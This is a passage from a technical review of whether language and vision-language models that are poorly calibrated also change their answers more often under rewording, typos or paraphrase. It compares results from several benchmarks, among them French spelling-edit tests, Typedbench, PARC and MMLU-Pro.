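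Robustness to one kind of image change doesn't always extend to another. Grabinski and colleagues tested ordinary and robust classifiers on images with random alterations that adversarial training hadn't prepared the robust ones for. On the CIFAR datasets, the ordinary classifiers did at least as well as the robust ones. But on ImageNet, an ordinary classifier was right on only 11% of the altered images, while robust ones were right on 42% to 61%.

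Crops, mirror images and mild color changes are the image changes most like paraphrases, because people choose them to preserve the content. But a paraphrase replaces whole words, so it can't be made arbitrarily small, and a phrasing can push many answers in the same direction. In the vision-language models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, stability under image changes was only weakly related to stability under rewording. Calibration results for images whose predicted labels change easily may therefore not hold for questions whose answers change with rewording.

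Tao and colleagues took their idea from language models, reasoning that a model confident that 5 + 3 is 8 should give the same answer when someone rephrases the sum. They tested it only on images. Yang and colleagues ran the closest test on text, using Mistral-7B. Confidence based on agreement among answers to reworded questions was better calibrated than confidence based on the logits, but accuracy fell, much as it did for images when the color changes were too strong.

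## Whether the link holds in general vision-language and text classifiers

In general text classifiers, as in the medical models, the answers that flip after small changes to a question mostly have small margins. It is harder to tell whether those answers also have more calibration error, because most studies measure calibration for a whole model and not separately for answers that flip and answers that stay the same. Several studies allow a rougher comparison of whether better-calibrated models flip less.

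### Small edits to French texts

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tests three sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of language models, on seven kinds of French question, from rating product reviews to mathematics, with two to five possible answers each. Each of the 4,200 questions comes in an original, a lightly edited and a heavily edited version, and the heavy version keeps the light edits and adds more. The edits drop apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), remove accents or replace a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. Heavy editing changes about one word in 20 when it drops apostrophes and one in ten when it removes accents or adds typos.

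These edits keep the words and damage only their spelling, so they are not paraphrases. Small, scattered spelling errors may act more like random noise than a new phrasing does. That would favour the boundary account, which predicts flips best when shifts are moderate and similar across questions.

The heavy edits changed between 4.5% and 11.5% of answers, depending on the model. For changes from correct to incorrect, the benchmark sorts the originally correct answers into quarters by margin, measured as the gap between the two highest probabilities. The last two columns below follow from the published counts for heavy edits:

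| Model | Share of these flips in the lowest-margin quarter | Flip rate in that quarter | Flip rate in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 87% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

This strongly supports the boundary account's first prediction, that questions whose answers flip have smaller margins. But even in the lowest quarter, most answers did not change.

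When a heavy edit turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival fell by an average of 3.81 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 in Qwen3-32B. Most of this difference comes from the different scales of the two models' scores. Dividing each shift by the temperature that best calibrates the model (2.38 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B) gives 1.60 and 1.06. Gemma-3-27B's larger scale makes it overconfident and enlarges its margins along with its shifts.

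The benchmark also includes a test that deletes the altered words. Across all questions, the models favoured the correct answer more with the misspelled words than without them. But among Gemma-3-4B's flips under heavy edits, deleting the words gave better results than misspelling them, by an average of 1.5 on the same scale. In the Qwen models, this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Gemma result may mean that some misspellings mislead the model, as expected under the wording account. However, flips are by definition cases where the misspelled version went badly, so almost any other version of the same question would tend to look better.

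### Calibration on the edited texts

The heavy edits barely changed calibration error. ECE rose in five models and fell in one, always by less than one percentage point, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Average confidence fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points and accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

This is weak evidence against a common cause, because ECE had little room to change. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so even if confidence had stayed the same, the average gap between the two could have widened by no more than that. The published results also don't report calibration error separately for the questions whose answers flip, where it should be larger if the boundary account is right.

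With temperature scaling, the best temperature for each model on clean texts was within about 4% of its best temperature on edited texts. Applying the clean-text temperature to the heavily edited texts reduced Gemma-3-4B's ECE from 24.2% to 5.6% and Gemma-3-27B's from 16.6% to 3.1%. Most of the overconfidence in these models therefore comes from a logit scale that the edits hardly affect.

An automatic spelling and grammar checker raised accuracy on the heavily edited texts in all six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but ECE fell in three models and rose in three. Temperature scaling, by contrast, changed the models' confidence but not their answers, as we would expect if the wrong answers and the miscalibration had mostly separate causes. This leaves open the narrower boundary account, which concerns the calibration error that remains after temperature scaling, between 1.5% and 6.1% on these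 texts.

### Whether better-calibrated models flip less

Comparing whole models is a weak test of a common cause, because a developer can change a model's ECE by adjusting a single temperature without changing which paraphrases flip its prediction. Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. Less accurate models have more room for overconfidence and may also flip more often, even if nothing else connects the two failures.

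*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* doesn't report a Spearman correlation between calibration and flips, but its figures for the six models give 0.71 between ECE on the original texts and the flip rate under heavy edits. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. With six models, 0.71 is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and flips is −0.89, so accuracy predicts flips better than calibration does. Gemma-3-27B has a much higher ECE than Qwen3-8B (16.4% against 4.7%), but their flip rates are similar (5.4% and 5.9%).

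*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six "System One" models, which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list without writing any text. They were TypeSafe AI's commercial model Jev; two versions of the open model Laya; and three sizes of the open model Kev. The researchers generated 500 customer support tickets and 500 emails, and derived the correct answers from stated rules. They asked the models six questions, such as whether a customer was angry or an email was a phishing attack, in several wordings.

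They measured calibration with smooth calibration error, a version of ECE that doesn't use bins, and counted how often the leading answer changed between wordings. The table shows the range across the six models for each question. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Question | Calibration error | Flip rate | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | 0.015–0.194 | 0.9–11.4% | 0.84 |
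| Is the customer angry? | 0.045–0.282 | 0.3–20.3% | 0.43 |
| How high is the ticket's priority? | 0.049–0.130 | 20.9–40.0% | 0.49 |
| Is the email a phishing attack? | 0.072–0.200 | 0.2–22.7% | −0.60 |
| What kind of attack is it? | 0.014–0.408 | 0.6–11.5% | 0.54 |
| How urgent does the email claim to be? | 0.004–0.336 | 0–10.7% | 0.76 |

Five of the six correlations are positive, but none reaches 0.89. The correlations are not independent, because every row uses the same six models, and five of those come from two families.

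On the phishing question, the English version of Laya had the lowest calibration error but flipped its answers most often. Jev almost never flipped, but its calibration error was 0.123. Jev was right at least 98.4% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.016 of that error, and nearly all the rest must be underconfidence. Jev and the Kev models were underconfident on most of the six questions. Even the positive correlations are therefore little evidence for or against the boundary account, which is about overconfidence.

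Sharma and colleagues also corrected for ECE's tendency to be above zero by chance. For each model, they simulated answers from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and calculated the resulting ECE. With 500 questions, this "noise floor" ranged from 0.002 to 0.049. One version of Laya had an ECE only 1.3 times its noise floor on ticket priority, which is within the range of chance. It was right on 38% of the tickets and its flip rate was 29%, so a model can be close to perfectly calibrated and still flip often.

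Two ordinary language models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers restricted Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-9B to answering with option letters and asked both for the ticket priority, using the same wordings of the rule. Gemma's ECE was 25 times its noise floor, but its accuracy stayed between 64% and 71% across the wordings. Qwen's ECE was only 1.9 times its noise floor, but its accuracy ranged from 33% to 58%.

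Another of their tests produced calibration error by removing information. A ticket's priority depends partly on the customer's tier, such as "free" or "enterprise". When the researchers deleted the tier, two adjacent priority levels fitted the ticket equally well, so a model could be right only about half the time. Jev's top answer still had an average probability of 89%, compared with averages of 28% to 51% for the Kev models. Jev was overconfident by almost 40 percentage points on answers that were, on average, far from its decision boundary.

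### Results that depend on the measure

The apparent link between calibration and wording sensitivity can depend on how researchers measure confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the confidence of five small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, both from token probabilities and by asking the models to state it. They also measured each model's spread, the difference between its best and worst accuracy over four versions of the prompt:

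| Model | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.085 | 0.625 | 6.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.125 | 0.707 | 1.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.192 | 0.608 | 10.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.673 | 18.8 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.497 | 0.783 | 15.6 points |

The rank correlation between ECE and spread, calculated from these figures, is 0.80 for the first measure of ECE and 0.10 for the second. With only five models, even 0.80 isn't significant.

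Spread also differs from a flip rate. If a model answers only the first half of a test correctly with one wording and only the second half with another, its accuracy is 50% both times and the spread is zero, although the model's answer to every question changes. The four prompts were not all paraphrases, because one added three worked examples and another left out the instruction. A model's spread can also vary widely between tests. Mistral-7B's was 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro but 50 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews that models label positive or negative.

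*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of vision-language models, testing 22 models on seven datasets. Six of the datasets ask which of two photographs better fits a description, such as which animal has longer fur. *PARC* used a language model to turn each question into an instruction, shorten it or make it wordier. It also changed the meaning of questions, for instance by adding "not", and altered the pictures both with and without changing their meaning.

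Of the three rewordings, making the question wordier changed the most answers. The published scores for NYU-Depth V2, a dataset about distances in indoor photographs, imply that wordier questions changed about one answer in four, averaged over all the models, and that rephrasing the question as an instruction changed about one in ten. Wordier questions also reduced the models' accuracy and certainty the most.

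Schmalfuss and colleagues use "calibration" to mean rescaling a score so that zero is chance and one is perfect, which is different from the sense in "calibration error". Their closest measure to confidence is certainty, which depends on how many answers the model treats as likely. The Pearson correlation between certainty and consistency, calculated from the averages for the 22 models, is 0.78. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with consistency, and controlling for accuracy reduces the correlation between certainty and consistency to about 0.28.

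Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy follows from their definitions. If a model is right on 90% of two-option questions under each of two wordings, its answers can differ on at most 20% of them. The consistency score also rises when a model changes its answer in response to a change in the question's meaning, so it depends on understanding as well as stability.

PARC's certainty measure can't show whether a model is overconfident, because it comes from conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set how probable an answer must be to count as likely. For a two-option question, dividing all of a model's logits by two would lower its confidence, but the threshold would adjust and the same answers would still count as likely. PARC can therefore show that accurate models are more consistent, but not that well-calibrated models are.

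### Rewording the answers instead of the question

Some classifiers read a description of each possible answer, which users can also reword. *Typedbench* includes variations that remove the descriptions of the attack types or add exclusions to them. The middle-sized Kev model's accuracy ranged from 70% to 94% across all wordings of the attack-type question, and the lowest scores came from changes to the descriptions. These changes add or remove information, so they are not strict paraphrases.

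Models such as CLIP, which match images to text, depend on this kind of wording for every prediction. Suppose a well-calibrated model chooses between "sofa" and "armchair", and replacing "sofa" with "couch" adds 1 to every margin in favour of that answer. Pictures with margins between −1 and 0 change from "armchair" to "couch". The model is now overconfident on these pictures by 23 to 24 percentage points, because the new word raised its confidence in that answer but the pictures are the same.

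The change in wording would then cause both the calibration error and the flips. Closeness to the boundary would only determine which pictures flip. A researcher who measured calibration only under the new name could easily take the result as support for the boundary account. Comparing both wordings would show that the model was well calibrated on the same pictures before the change.

### Questions with more than two answers

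With more than two answers, entropy and the margin can rank questions differently, because the margin depends only on the top two answers, while entropy depends on all of them. A flip happens when any other answer overtakes the top one, so neither measure is sufficient on its own.

Suppose two questions both have a margin of 2 logits, and a paraphrase shifts the gap between the leading answer and each rival by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s = 1. If the first question has one serious rival, its answer flips 2.3% of the time. If the second has two equally strong rivals, the chance can be as high as 4.6%. Entropy is higher for the second question, even though the margins are equal. But entropy can also be misleading, because it rises when a model spreads a little probability over many answers with no realistic chance of winning.

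Temperature scaling causes a further problem. For a yes/no model it never changes which of two answers is more confident, but with three options it can. Consider one question with logits of 2, 0 and −10 and another with logits of 2.5, 0 and 0:

| Question | Margin | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serious rival | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Two equal rivals | 2.5 | 85.9% | 98.7% |

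The model is more confident about the first question at T = 1 and about the second at T = 0.5, and their order by entropy also reverses. Recalibration can therefore change how well entropy or confidence predicts flips, even though it changes none of the flips. Temperature scaling doesn't change how questions rank by the gap between their logits, so that gap is the safer measure for comparing flips before and after scaling.

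### Abstaining when the answers disagree

A user who can't see a model's logits can still reword a question and check whether the answer stays the same. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) proposes using agreement across rephrasings to decide when a vision-language model should abstain. Rosenfeld and colleagues' study of natural images supports the idea, since answers that stayed the same under every rewording were more often right.

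Agreement is a coarse measure of reliability. With s = 1, all five of a question's paraphrases give the original answer about 89% of the time at a margin of 2 and more than 99% of the time at a margin of 3. Most questions at both margins therefore look equally reliable by agreement, although a well-calibrated model would be wrong on 12% of those at a margin of 2 and 5% of those at a margin of 3. Unlike the margin, however, agreement can catch a confident answer that changes under a particular wording.

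Conformal prediction is another way to decide when to abstain. It returns a set of answers, chosen so that the set contains the correct one for, say, 90% of new questions. The user can accept the answer if the set contains only one and refer the question to a person if it contains several. Like Kalita and Singh's guarantee for flips, the 90% guarantee can fail when the new questions differ from those used to set the threshold, as they do when users reword only the new ones.

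Suppose that a yes/no model's margins in favour of the correct answer are normally distributed with a mean of 2, and that 90% of them are above −1. The method then returns both answers whenever the margin is between −1 and 1. If users reword the new questions in ways that shift the margins independently, with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the returned set contains the correct answer only about 84% of the time. Rewording the labelled questions in the same way would restore the 90%, but the method would have to return both answers for any margin between about −1.9 and 1.9, so more questions would go to a person.

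### Free-text answers

A model that writes its answer freely has no fixed list of logits from which to calculate a margin. "Pneumonia" and "The patient has pneumonia" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either string understates the model's confidence in the answer. A researcher would have to sample many responses and group them by meaning before measuring calibration or flips. Schmalfuss and colleagues kept to multiple-choice questions partly because scoring free text requires a second language model, which adds noise and bias.

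Even small scoring errors matter when flips are rare. If the scorer misreads 2% of yes/no answers at random, two matching answers will appear to differ about 4% of the time. MedGemma's answers differed on 4.8% of pairs on MIMIC-CXR, which is only slightly more.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a much larger scoring error. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, five models were right 71% to 90% of the time when prompted for a direct answer. When they were prompted to reason first, their measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%. The scorer checked for the answer at the start of the response, where the models had begun to reason. A scorer that searched the same responses for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. Comparing the two prompts without correcting the scorer would have counted most of those failures as flips.

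Confidence is just as easy to misread. For Mistral-7B on the film reviews, one prompt gave an ECE of 0.891 when the researchers used the raw probability of the answer's first token and 0.066 when they counted only the probability assigned to valid answers. With another prompt, the model gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its responses, although the request to state its confidence hadn't changed. A study of free-text answers therefore has to check whether a new wording changed the model's answer or confidence, or only the scorer's ability to read them.
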